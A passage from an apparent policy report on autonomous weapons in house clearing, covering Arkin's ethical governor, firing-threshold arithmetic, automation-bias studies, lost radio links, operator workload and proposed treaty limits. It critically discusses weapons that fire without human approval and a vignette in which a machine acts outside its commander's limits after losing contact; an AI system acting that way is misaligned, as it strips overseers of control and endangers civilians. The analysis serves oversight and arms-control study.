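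Thibeau's proposal would rule out a shoot-on-detection rule in an occupied town, and it uses words that every platoon already knows. But it leaves a gap for self-defence. He says that "hold" in a city means a human authorises each engagement, yet his own definition, like the Army manual's, also permits fire in self-defence. U.S. Air Force doctrine treats self-defence as inherent in all rules of engagement and weapon control procedures. A soldier needs that exception because he could die. If it also applied to a machine, the machine could kill the resident with the shotgun to protect itself, without a human order. For an autonomous weapon, "hold" would have to mean firing only on a human order, or the rules would have to exclude damage to the machine as a reason to kill.

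Thibeau answers people who distrust commanders by arguing that armies already trust them to set the same statuses for soldiers, and that a status is a decision "with a name and an owner". He concedes that a wrong choice produces civilian casualties. At Haditha, Marines wrongly expected the town to have been evacuated, and no court convicted anyone of the killings. Knowing who made the decision helps an investigator, but it doesn't guarantee that the decision was sound or that anyone will be held accountable. A commander who wrongly believes a district is empty would also loosen the rule for every machine he sends there.

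### Arkin's argument for a patient robot

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, writes in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that armed robots do not need self-preservation as a foremost drive, and that a commander can sacrifice one if necessary. They could therefore take risks on behalf of civilians and hold fire when identification is uncertain, even when waiting might kill a soldier in the same position. He contrasts this "first-do-no-harm" approach with shooting first and asking questions later, which is very nearly what Wuterich told his men to do at Haditha.

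Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors than people, to combine information faster and to feel neither anger nor fear. He hopes they can avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. The commanders at Shejaiya may have done this when they repeatedly took calls for help to be traps. Arkin compares robots with human soldiers, whose record he considers dismal. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) gives this view some support. It cites an analysis that blamed misidentification for about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan, and people made most of those errors.

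Arkin has named building clearing as a use for robots at least twice. In an essay on the website of the public radio programme The World (2013), written before his 2009 book on the subject came out, he foresaw robots working with troops on specialised tasks "such as counter-sniper or building clearing missions". In *Counterpoint*, Arkin (2015) listed room clearing among the missions narrow enough for what he calls bounded morality, meaning that the machine has to behave well only in the situations its designers built it for.

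His conditions would exclude most of the houses this report is about. He wants such robots used in high-intensity wars between states, not in counterinsurgencies, so that they seldom meet civilians. He also wants them to work alongside soldiers, who could override them. In his essay for The World, he writes that they are not meant for places with high concentrations of civilians. A room is a small, well-defined space, but the people inside could be almost anyone, so designers probably could not foresee every situation there.

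Arkin supports the weapons only conditionally. He has called for a moratorium while research continues, and says he would want the technology banned if it cannot reduce collateral damage.

#### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory designed a constraint system to enforce this kind of restraint. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes a shot and the weapon itself, and it checks several conditions:

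1. The machine must be sufficiently certain of the target's identity. People set the required level before the mission.
2. The shot must not break any prohibition drawn from the law of war or the rules of engagement.
3. At least one active rule must positively require the shot. The absence of a prohibition is not enough.
4. The expected harm to civilians must not be too high for the military importance of the target.

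If a condition fails, the governor blocks the shot. If a rule caused the block, the governor also reports which one, so that the machine or its operator can choose another plan. The prohibitions taken from the law of war stay in place from one mission to the next, and changing them takes two keys. If a fighter surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, the system should reclassify him as a noncombatant and tell friendly troops to take him prisoner.

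Requiring a positive reason to fire is the most useful feature of a rule for clearing a house, because the machine then holds fire by default, whereas a shoot-on-detection rule makes firing the default.

The governor, however, depends on recognition software, and its design assumes that this software can identify targets accurately in combat and reliably measure its own uncertainty. If the software labels the armed hostage a combatant with 97% certainty, all the later checks start from that mistake. Arkin acknowledges that recognising targets on the spot and people who are hors de combat are profound unsolved challenges. He describes the prototype, which his group tested only in simulation, as "baby-steps".

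### Other reasons to shoot quickly

Arkin's argument deals with the danger to whoever enters the room, but delay can still endanger soldiers outside. The hostage could also die if the machine waits after detecting a fighter turning a rifle on him.

A rule could allow for this by letting the machine defend people but not itself. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, even human forces' right of self-defence may or may not extend to defending others, and commanders normally settle the point in special instructions. Under such a rule, the software would have to work out who is threatening whom. It might mistake a resident who has picked up a gun to protect his family from the fighters for an attacker.

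Commanders may also be less willing to sacrifice a robot than Arkin assumes. A company with only two robots will have to send soldiers through the door once both are wrecked. Fighters who learn that the machine never shoots first will shoot at it first. A commander who has lost a few machines has an obvious reason to loosen the rule, and he may believe that doing so protects his soldiers.

Tempo creates similar pressure. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, values autonomy partly because it shortens the time between finding a target and attacking it. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, he writes that the side that does this faster has a significant advantage and can end a war sooner, with fewer casualties on both sides. He also writes that uncrewed aircraft can stay over a target long enough to take "all the time necessary to be sure".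 The same machine may be capable of both, and its orders determine whether it attacks quickly or waits to be more certain. A small indoor drone has little time for either because its battery life is short.

Armies do sometimes choose restraint. The Pentagon developed and successfully tested LOCAAS, a flying weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers, but never fielded it. According to CNAS, defence leaders worried that the risk of unintended attacks was too high. A data link to an operator could have reduced the risk, but it would have added cost and created new vulnerabilities. Such caution is probably easier with a weapon still in development than with a machine in a house from which someone is shooting at your platoon.

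### How sure should the machine be?

The trade-off between stopping fighters and sparing civilians can be written as a formula. Let *B* be the benefit of stopping a fighter, *L* the loss from wrongly killing a civilian, and *p* the probability that the person is a fighter. Firing then has an expected value of *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*. If holding fire counts as zero, firing is worthwhile only when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*).

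| Loss from killing a civilian | Minimum probability that the person is a fighter |
|---|---|
| Same as the benefit of stopping a fighter | 50% |
| 2 times the benefit | 67% |
| 4.5 times | 82% |
| 20 times | 95% |
| 100 times | 99% |

In the invented house with two fighters and eight civilians, a person the machine identified as a fighter was one about 82% of the time. A commander who sets *L* at 20*B* should not let the machine fire on that evidence, but one who sets it at 2*B* should. A better sensor would not settle their disagreement about values, but it could raise *p* enough for both to accept the shot.

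When a machine enters the doorway instead of a soldier, a shot no longer saves the soldier's life, so *B* falls while *L* stays the same. If *B* falls by half, a commander who started with *L* = 20*B* now has a loss 40 times the benefit, and his threshold rises from 95% to nearly 98%. This is Arkin's argument in numbers. But if the fighter is about to kill the hostage, *B* rises and the threshold falls.

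#### The value of a second look

The formula compares firing now with not firing at all, but a machine can often look again. Suppose it must identify someone as a fighter twice before it shoots, and the second look is independent of the first, with the same 90% and 5% rates.

| Rule in the ten-person house | Fighters under fire (average) | Civilians under fire (average) | Chance that a target is a fighter |
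|---|---|---|---|
| Fire after one identification | 1.62 | 0.36 | 82% |
| Fire after two | 1.46 | 0.018 | 99% |

The second look removes 95% of the civilians from the line of fire and lets about one more fighter escape in every six houses. With *L* = 20*B*, the expected value per house is 1.62*B* − 7.2*B*, or about −5.6*B*, when firing after one identification and about +1.1*B* when firing after two. With *L* = 2*B*, the values are 0.9*B* and 1.4*B*. So even a commander whose threshold would allow an immediate shot does better by waiting, if the harm from the delay is less than about half the benefit of stopping one fighter.

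The gain depends on the second look being independent of the first. If dust or a sofa caused the first mistake, another frame from the same camera will probably repeat it, and the real probability will stay close to 82%. Waiting helps most when it brings a different kind of evidence, such as a voice or a view of the person's hands.

### Why the law asks for more than a number

The formula gives the wrong answer for an unconscious fighter because *p* is only the probability that he is an enemy fighter. That probability can be 100%, which exceeds any threshold, but the law still forbids shooting him because he is hors de combat.

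It also allows trades that the law does not. If stopping a particular fighter is worth twice as much as the loss from killing a civilian, the threshold falls to 33%, and the machine may shoot someone who is twice as likely to be a civilian as a fighter. Under the law, a person whose status is in doubt is presumed to be a civilian, however valuable a target they might turn out to be, and proportionality applies only once the target is lawful.

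It is also unclear where *p* would come from. A confidence score of 95% from the recognition software doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the person is a fighter. Because of the base-rate effect, that chance also depends on who was in the house to begin with, which the machine usually cannot determine.

Defenders of thresholds can reply that soldiers make the same trade-off without writing it down, and that a lawyer or a parliament can at least object to a stated figure. That is a good reason to use a threshold as an extra check that can block shots other rules would allow, but not to treat a high score as permission to fire. In the ICRC's view, a person must still judge whether the attack is lawful, and much of that judgement concerns things the formula omits, such as whether the man is trying to surrender.

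### What the machine should do when in doubt

Rules that forbid a machine to fire should also specify what it does instead. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, as CNAS quotes it, addressed a related problem by requiring a weapon to end an engagement, or seek further human input before continuing, if it could not finish within the time its commander intended. A machine in a house has at least five possible responses to doubt.

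The machine can **stop**, holding its fire and staying where it is. This is the safest default for the people inside, although an armed machine in a bedroom doorway may terrify a family into running, and a machine with a poor target profile might classify that sudden movement as an attack.

**Withdrawing** from the room removes the threat that the machine itself poses, but it also gives fighters time to move or prepare, and soldiers lose sight of any hostage inside. Withdrawal makes most sense when the machine's presence makes people's behavior harder to interpret.

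If it is unclear whether a person is a combatant, the machine should keep watching, because a few more seconds may show that the long object they are holding is a crutch. If the evidence is no better after a minute, the person is still entitled to be treated as a civilian, and the rules should not allow a shot just because time has passed.

The machine can relay a spoken question from a soldier outside and send back the answer. This is better than playing a recorded order because the soldier can respond to what he hears. As with warnings before entry, a lack of reply proves very little.

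**Using less force**, such as a device meant to stun or disorient someone, may give soldiers time to reach him without killing him. Such devices can still kill, especially the old, the sick and small children. When Russian forces pumped an incapacitating gas into a Moscow theatre in 2002 to end a siege, about 130 hostages died, most of them from the gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention also bars armies from using riot-control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare, though police may use them. Less force therefore needs its own justification, and uncertainty about who someone is is not one.

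All five responses work only if commanders accept the result. If they count every withdrawal as a failed mission, the people who set the machine's thresholds will soon lower them.

### The police standard, Dallas and San Francisco

Police who storm a house to free a hostage work under stricter rules than soldiers, who may attack an enemy fighter even while he sleeps. The United Nations' Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms (1990) allow intentional lethal use of firearms only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life", so a police officer may not shoot a sleeping kidnapper. Police must also identify themselves and give a warning unless doing so would create undue danger.

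Even if a machine could recognise the hostage-taker perfectly, making *p* in the formula 100%, it would thus also have to establish that he was about to kill or seriously injure someone and that nothing less than lethal force would stop him. Otherwise the shot would be unlawful.

In July 2016, Dallas police became the first in the United States to kill a suspect with a robot, according to *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022). A sniper had killed five officers and injured nine other people. After hours of negotiation, police sent a remotely controlled robot close to him with an explosive charge and detonated it. People chose the target and when to detonate the charge, so this was not an autonomous weapon.

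Police in Dallas had much less uncertainty than soldiers do in an unknown house. They knew who the man was, where he was and what he had done, and they had talked to him. The difficult question was whether it was necessary to kill him. Arkin's argument implies that police could more easily keep waiting once a robot could approach him without risking an officer. But he still had a rifle, and the officers containing him remained in danger. The method would also have been useless with a hostage beside him, because the explosion would have hit them both.

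San Francisco considered the question in 2022, after a new California law required police to list their military-grade equipment and seek public approval for its use. Har and Lauer report that the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 on 29 November to let police use robots armed with explosives when lives were at stake and there was no alternative. Only a few senior officers could have authorised their use. Supporters wanted the option for an emergency like the one in Dallas, while opponents feared that police would come to use it more widely.

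After protests, the supervisors reversed the approval a week later, on 6 December. They temporarily barred police from using robots to kill and sent the question back to a committee. Police could still send robots into dangerous places and use them to talk to people who had barricaded themselves inside, which is how police elsewhere had mostly used them.

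## Human approval and supervision from outside the building

The Dallas police talked with the suspect for hours before they killed him. A soldier deciding from outside an unknown house whether to approve a drone's shot may have only a few seconds of video and a software-generated label for a stranger. Requiring his approval protects the people inside only if he has enough time and information to refuse.

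Elbit Systems' brochure *LANIUS* (2022) describes a quadcopter weighing at most 1.25 kilograms that finds its own way into a building, maps the rooms and identifies "combatants and non-combatants" among the occupants. It can carry an explosive charge, but a person must approve each attack. As long as that requirement holds, the Lanius is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. The brochure doesn't explain whether a customer could switch the requirement off.

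All of these claims come from the manufacturer, Elbit Systems, which gives no error rates and does not explain how the software tells a combatant from anyone else. Lappin's article for the defence publisher Janes, *Elbit launches Lanius search-and-attack quadcopter*, attributes the claims to the company and describes a promotional video. Neither document contains an independent test of the mapping, the classification or the approval step, so a buyer could not use them to work out how often an operator would receive a request to kill a civilian.

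### One request for approval

Suppose the drone enters the upstairs room of the two-storey house and labels the hostage a combatant because he is standing next to a man with a rifle. According to Elbit Systems, the operator receives live video, the location and the system's identification of the person. The operator sees only what the camera is pointing at, so he may miss someone behind the door. The brochure lists cameras and a motion sensor but no microphone, so he might not hear the hostage call for help. Besides checking the label, he has to consider who is standing near the target, because an explosive charge can kill them too.

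Everything he sees is slightly out of date. With invented but plausible delays, the request might go like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The software labels the man a combatant |
| 0.3 s | The picture reaches the operator |
| 5.3 s | The operator approves after watching for five seconds |
| 5.5 s | The approval reaches the drone |
| 7 s | The drone reaches the man and detonates |

The attack comes seven seconds after the image that prompted the request. Even the last frame the operator saw before approving is two seconds old by then, which is long enough for a man to drop a rifle or a child to run across the room.

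The gap between approval and attack can be much longer. In one scene of Elbit's video, as Lappin describes it, a Lanius lands and waits for someone to come through a closed door, then flies at the person and detonates. Lappin doesn't say when the operator approved the attack. If the operator approved it after the door opened, he had a moment to look at the person, but if he approved it earlier, he authorized an attack on whoever came out, which is a shoot-on-detection rule approved by a human.

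### Why a stop button protects less

Under human supervision, the weapon attacks unless the operator stops it. Suppose an attack takes 1.5 seconds from the moment the software selects a target. If the picture reaches the operator 0.3 seconds late and the stop command takes 0.2 seconds to reach the weapon, the operator has one second to recognise a mistake and press the button. Drivers often take longer than that to press the brake for an unexpected obstacle, which is easier to recognise than a hostage.

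Slowing the weapon down would give him more time, but it would not change what happens when he does nothing.

| Problem outside the house | Under human approval | Under human supervision |
|---|---|---|
| The operator is looking at another screen | No shot | The weapon fires |
| He can't tell who the person is | No shot, unless he guesses | The weapon fires, unless he stops it to be safe |
| The radio link fails | No shot | The weapon fires, unless its designers made it hold fire |
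| He mistakes a civilian for a fighter | The weapon fires | The weapon fires |

A stop command also works only if the weapon receives it. At Shejaiya, two soldiers shot Yotam Haim because they had not heard the order to hold fire, and a lost radio message would likewise keep an autonomous weapon from receiving that order.

A person may have little control over a weapon once it can fire on its own. CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses operations for the US military, describes an example from Iraq on 2 April 2003. A Patriot air-defence battery's software misclassified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile, although an early-warning aircraft had reported the jet as friendly. The operator's last real chance to prevent the launch came before he ordered the launchers into operating mode, and he gave that order without checking the available information. A few seconds later the system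 fired automatically and killed the pilot.

The bottom row of the table shows the weakness of approval, which can occur without a machine. In Kunar, Afghanistan, in May 2011, US soldiers whose post had been attacked every day for a week saw people who appeared to be digging on a nearby ridge, one of whom seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. According to CNA, they were cutting grass with sickles, and the attack the commander approved killed one girl and wounded four, aged 6 to 17.

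Software adds the risk that the person approving the shot will stop using their own judgement. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which warned that an operator "reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little if any judgement.

### Experiments on over-reliance

Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested it by asking volunteers to direct a simulated armed drone. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants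 could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot's introduction warned that it could make mistakes, but participants didn't know that its opinions were random.

| Result | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identification changed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decision to kill or spare reversed after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
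| Identification correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After a disagreement, the online group was less accurate than chance, because most of the answers they gave up had been right. Random agreement also gave people unwarranted confidence, raising it by about 16 percentage points in both groups. The robot's humanlike manner made little difference. When a machine without a face or gestures displayed its answer in a text box, people still changed their identification in 65.1% of disagreements, so a plain label on a soldier's screen could be just as persuasive.

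Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task was very unlike an operator's job. The participants had no relevant training, and the picture they were judging no longer contained the information they needed. They could check the robot's assessment only against their own uncertain memory, whereas an operator with live video can look again.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) included participants closer to soldiers. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from what they took to be an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right.

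In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to an algorithm's wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those are percentages of all trials, including those in which the algorithm was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers' statistical model estimates rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These are the better figures for judging how often an operator might approve a bad request.

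Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates their distrust. The 516 cadet trials are close to the total number of easier rounds with an algorithm's advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524), so the count seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had no need to change their answer.

Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An army that tells its operators a drone is "extensively tested" may therefore make them more likely to defer to it in a dark, furnished house, even if every test took place in daylight.

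The cadets resemble trained operators more than Holbrook's volunteers do, but they were still students, with an average age of about 23, answering a survey for a small course bonus. They were not under fire, and they were identifying aircraft, which have fixed recognition features that people in a house lack. The cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is close to guessing. Military training and the way West Point selects its students may each explain some of the difference between the groups.

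*Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of AI advice on military ethical dilemmas, found open scepticism. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and nobody with the robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. But people often can't tell how much advice has influenced them, so their own accounts are weaker evidence than a count of changed decisions.

Reversal rates were far higher in Holbrook's experiments than in Kahn's, possibly because Kahn's participants could check the picture and Holbrook's could not, though the studies also differ in many other ways. The difference matters for the people in the house. In the earlier example of two fighters and eight civilians, the machine wrongly flagged an average of 0.36 civilians per house. The weapon would fire at about three civilians in a hundred such houses if the operator approved 8.3% of those false requests,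 and at about 22 if he approved 60%.

### When walls cut the radio link

Walls and floors absorb and reflect radio waves, and the steel in reinforced concrete increases the loss. The losses multiply with each wall, so if each let through a tenth of the signal's power, only a thousandth would remain after three. Reflections can also cancel each other out, so a drone may lose contact by moving a metre or turning a corner. Higher frequencies can carry more video data but generally pass through walls less well. The Lanius communicates by Wi-Fi or a software-defined radio, and Elbit Systems gives no indoor range for either.

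Live video takes far more data than a short message, so on a weak connection the operator's picture may freeze while the label "combatant" still appears and the approval button still works. The system should disable the button whenever the live picture stops, so that the operator cannot give approval based on the label alone.

A commander who loses contact with a drone on the stairs has a strong reason to want one that can keep operating without a connection. The Lanius can fly for only seven minutes, which leaves little time to restore contact. Jamming has already pushed armies in Ukraine towards last-mile autonomy, and inside a house the next step would be to let the software choose whom to attack as well.

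A safer default is to let a machine without a link keep moving, wait or return to where the signal was good, but not fire. The 2012 US directive's requirement to stop or seek human input follows the same principle.

Requiring a weapon to hold fire when it loses contact with its operator has real military disadvantages. Fighters could protect themselves by jamming its radio or moving to the cellar. A drone that had lost contact would do nothing if it found a captor about to shoot a hostage, and soldiers might have to go down to the cellar themselves. An army can make lost contact less likely by placing a second drone in the hallway as a relay, or by using a fibre-optic cable, which resists jamming but may snag on doors and furniture. Neither will work everywhere. In a house that may contain civilians, the remaining disadvantages seem worth accepting, because the alternative is to let a weapon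 choose whom to kill when nobody can see what it is doing.

### Safeguards around an approval

If every engagement needs approval, the operator must see each person targeted and decide on each one separately, rather than give a single approval for "the fighters inside". With an explosive weapon, he also needs to see who else is close by, or he may approve their deaths without knowing it. This slows the response, particularly if several fighters attack at once.

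#### A second reviewer

A second person can prevent a mistaken attack only if their warning reaches whoever decides to fire. In Uruzgan, Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010, analysts watching video from a Predator drone reported children with a group of vehicles, but they could speak only to the drone's crew. According to CNA, the crew's descriptions were often more aggressive than the analysts', and the troops on the ground who made the decision never learned of the children. Helicopters attacked the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties. The pilots stopped when they saw people running in the bright clothing that Afghan women often wear.

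A second reviewer, like a second look by the machine, adds little if he is likely to repeat the first reviewer's mistake. He should therefore see the video without knowing the first reviewer's answer, and either reviewer should be able to block the shot. This requires another trained person and some extra seconds, and two reviewers will also refuse more attacks on real fighters than one would.

#### Video beside the label

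An operator who sees the raw video can check the label against it. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to deliberate before they receive a machine's recommendation, or showing the recommendation only on request. They cite another team's success with such measures in a task about planning healthy meals, and call for research on whether the measures would help with lethal decisions.

Their own experiments suggest that deciding first is not enough. Participants could look at the returning picture for as long as they liked, and they answered before seeing the robot's assessment. Most still changed their answer when the robot's was different. A stricter rule would make the operator's first "not a fighter" final unless new evidence arrived, so that the software's assessment could lead him to hold fire but not to shoot. Better video won't prevent every mistake, since the soldiers in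 Kunar were looking at the girls directly.

#### Expiry of old approvals

An approval should lapse after a few seconds, and immediately if the person leaves the picture, drops what he is holding or raises his hands. The operator would then have to look again before the drone could attack. This would prevent the long wait behind the closed door, and it would stop a drone from acting on an old approval after losing its link.

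To apply the rule, software must keep track of who is who. If the fighter and the hostage pass each other in a dark corridor, the software may transfer the approval to attack the fighter to the hostage, so approval should also lapse whenever two people overlap in the picture. Fighters could exploit the rule by repeatedly stepping out of view, forcing the operator to start again each time while the drone's battery drains.

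#### Fewer machines per operator

An operator who handles too many machines will either rush or fall behind. Suppose each machine sends a request once a minute on average and each request takes about 15 seconds to review. If requests arrive at random, review times vary, and the machines go on searching while they wait, a standard queueing formula gives these results:

| Machines | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before he looks | Requests that wait over 10 seconds |
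|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 5 s | 15% |
| 2 | 50% | 15 s | 36% |
| 3 | 75% | 45 s | 63% |
| 4 | 100% | Keeps growing | Eventually almost all |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Going from one machine to three makes the average wait nine times as long, even though the operator still appears to have a quarter of his time free. Under pressure, he can shorten the queue by spending only five seconds on each request, but approval then becomes a reflex. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (2025) describes a similar danger for pilots who supervise armed drones. If the AI rapidly produces a list of targets, the pilot may not notice that one of them is a civilian aircraft.

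Limiting how many machines one operator can supervise weakens one of the main reasons for buying them. Elbit Systems advertises "minimal user interaction" as an advantage of the Lanius, and Lappin reports that it can fly in a swarm with minimal human oversight. The limit should depend on the job. One soldier might manage several drones that are only mapping rooms, but when one of them sends a request to fire, the others should stop sending requests until the soldier has finished with it.

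#### Logs for investigators

To reconstruct a shot, investigators need the original sensor data, exactly what appeared on the operator's screen, the time of each message, the software version and the identity of the person who approved the shot. The log should also include refused requests, since they show how often the software was wrong. If an operator approved every request within two seconds, investigators would have good reason to doubt that he was evaluating them.

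An explosive attack by the Lanius drone is likely to destroy any record stored on board, so the drone would have to send its data out first, and a weak link may not carry it. Requiring a copy to be stored outside the house before any shot would solve this but add a delay. The log also won't be enough to identify the dead, so somebody still has to examine the bodies and speak to the survivors. Reviewing a log after the attack can't help the people who were in the room, but an operator who knows that others will review his decision may take more care over it.

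### Human judgement before the final decision

CNA argues that international talks have focused too much on who decides to fire. It wants a "safety net" of human decisions across the whole targeting process, from planning and intelligence to testing and policy. It would judge the result by how many people an army kills by mistake.

The argument is based on changes that the NATO-led force in Afghanistan made after an incident at Bala Balouk in May 2009 killed at least 26 civilians by the US estimate. Planners began to study normal daily life in an area so that soldiers would be less likely to mistake it for a threat. They also placed snipers in advance to reduce the need for artillery and bombs. The force caused fewer civilian casualties over time, with no apparent loss of military effectiveness or rise in its own casualties. CNA attributes this partly to soldiers having fewer decisions to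 make in the heat of the moment.

During the period studied, drone operations in Afghanistan had civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft, despite the drones' high-resolution cameras. CNA attributes this to complicated chains of command and information that did not reach the people who needed it. It adds that trust in the cameras had led forces to use inadequate procedures. Buyers of an indoor drone with good video could easily make the same mistake.

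At the two-storey house, the safety net would include asking the neighbours who lives there, checking for reports of missing hostages, and sending in an unarmed drone first, so some of the most useful decisions would come before anyone launched a weapon. But the Afghan reforms supplemented human decisions to fire, so they are not evidence that an army can drop the final approval. In Uruzgan, the earlier checks failed, and the killing stopped because pilots looked at the people they were shooting at. CNA also recommends using autonomous weapons in easier settings first, such as air defence or underwater operations, and describes telling civilians from insurgents in a city as one of the hardest tasks.

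The earlier stages of targeting may also involve fewer people. Kahn and colleagues cite research on the Maven Smart System, an American targeting platform, which found that 20 people achieved results comparable to those of a cell with more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war. Many of the 2,000 may have done routine work that software does better. But if the same software helps to find the target, describe it and recommend the attack, a single error can pass through several checks.

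#### Meaningful human command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, move the human role further from the moment of action than CNA does. They think "meaningful human control", a common phrase in debates about autonomous weapons, ties machines too closely to an operator. Continuous control needs a link that an enemy can jam, and it gives up the speed that makes autonomy attractive. They propose that a commander should set a mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and leave the method to the machine. Western armies already give orders to junior officers in much the same way, a practice called mission command.

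In one fictional example, an unarmed vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander has told it to stay hidden and to report any change of route that would add more than 5% to the journey. When a fallen tree blocks the track, the vehicle calculates that the detour will add 7% and asks for guidance. The message doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour because the commander's main aim is to save the soldier's life. The commander approves the detour when he learns of it later.

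This seems sensible for an ambulance, since a delay could kill the patient and the vehicle could still turn round if the commander objected. If a weapon followed the same logic after losing its link, it would decide that clearing the house was the commander's main aim and shoot someone outside the limits he had set. He could not undo the shooting by refusing approval afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues do not apply the vignette to firing, and they accept that the mutual trust behind mission command does not extend to machines. Their model could work for the search itself, with the drone choosing its route through the rooms and deciding when to turn back, provided the commander never delegated the decision to fire.

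## Legal and policy limits on autonomous weapons in occupied buildings

A commander who never delegates the decision to fire to a machine may just be following his own army's policy. Apart from the treaties on mines, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general law of war applies to them, but governments disagree about whether it is enough. The table lists four sets of limits, roughly from strictest to loosest, and shows how each would apply to a machine that chooses for itself whom to shoot in the two-storey house.

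| Limit | Legal force | Effect on the machine in the house |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty proposed by the ICRC | None yet | Banned |
| UN expert group's text of September 2026 | Agreed, but not binding | Restricted if it cannot comply with the law of war |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binds the Pentagon, which can change or waive it | Possible after testing and senior review |
| Legal review of new weapons | Treaty duty for parties to Additional Protocol I | Possible if the state's own lawyers find it lawful in expected use |

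### A proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans both autonomous weapons designed or used to target people and those whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

The ban on targeting people would prohibit using an autonomous weapon to clear an occupied house, however well the weapon had performed in tests and even if everyone inside were a fighter. Soldiers could still send in an unarmed robot, or a drone that attacks only after human approval.

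Earlier treaties offer precedents for banning a weapon's use against people while allowing its use against equipment. In 1997 most states banned landmines designed to be triggered by a person, but not anti-vehicle mines. A 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, but lasers for use against equipment remain lawful. The ICRC counts the laser protocol among the most successful weapons bans because states agreed on it before any army had fielded the weapon.

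Supporters of autonomous weapons can object that such a ban would also exclude a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. The ban would rest largely on a prediction, whereas the landmine ban followed decades of injuries. The objection is serious in principle but weaker indoors, because nobody has published error rates showing that a machine makes fewer mistakes than soldiers there.

The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply. The ICRC is most concerned about software that keeps learning after activation, and about swarms whose members interact in ways their makers did not foresee. But it also lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among the likely examples, and almost all modern image recognition uses machine learning. A broad reading would ban nearly every weapon that recognises targets by camera. A narrower reading would allow software that its makers froze before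 testing, since testers can measure how often it errs even if nobody can explain a particular error. The paper calls for "a reasonable degree of certainty" about a weapon's effects, which seems to leave room for the narrower reading.

#### Limits on the weapons that remain

The proposed treaty would still allow autonomous weapons that attack only objects, within strict limits. Suppose the fighters have mounted a machine gun at the upstairs window, and the soldiers have an autonomous weapon that attacks only heavy weapons.

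The ICRC would confine autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, radars and enemy weapons, because these remain lawful targets from one hour to the next. A machine gun firing from a house would qualify, but the house would not, because it is a home that became a military objective only through the fighters' use of it and may stop being one when they leave. Trucks pose the same problem, since the same model full of fleeing civilians could trigger a weapon meant to destroy utility trucks that soldiers have borrowed.

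The treaty would also limit how long the weapon operates, over what area, and how many times it can strike. A user would have to be able to supervise it and switch it off, as far as feasible. Otherwise the weapon would need a way to destroy or neutralise itself. In an occupied house it would have to neutralise itself, because an explosion could harm the people inside.

Finally, armies could use these weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. This would rule out attacking even the machine gun, because the family is downstairs.

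States have accepted similar limits before. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a weapon from its ban if it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each designed to engage a single target object, and meets certain other conditions. Protocols on incendiary weapons and booby traps also restrict their use more tightly where civilians are concentrated.

#### Judging every possible strike in advance

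These limits stem from the ICRC's view, described earlier, that the user of an autonomous weapon must judge before activating it whether every strike it might make would be lawful. Each limit reduces the number of outcomes the user has to consider.

In the invented house with two fighters and eight civilians, a machine with no limit on its strikes could fire at any combination of the ten people, which gives 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible outcomes. Only three of them involve fighters alone. If the machine can fire at no more than three people, there are 175 possible outcomes, and the same three are acceptable. If it can fire at one person only, there are ten outcomes, of which two are acceptable. The user's task has become much smaller, but most of the people the machine might choose are still civilians. (These are counts of what could happen. How likely each outcome is depends on the machine's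 error rates.)

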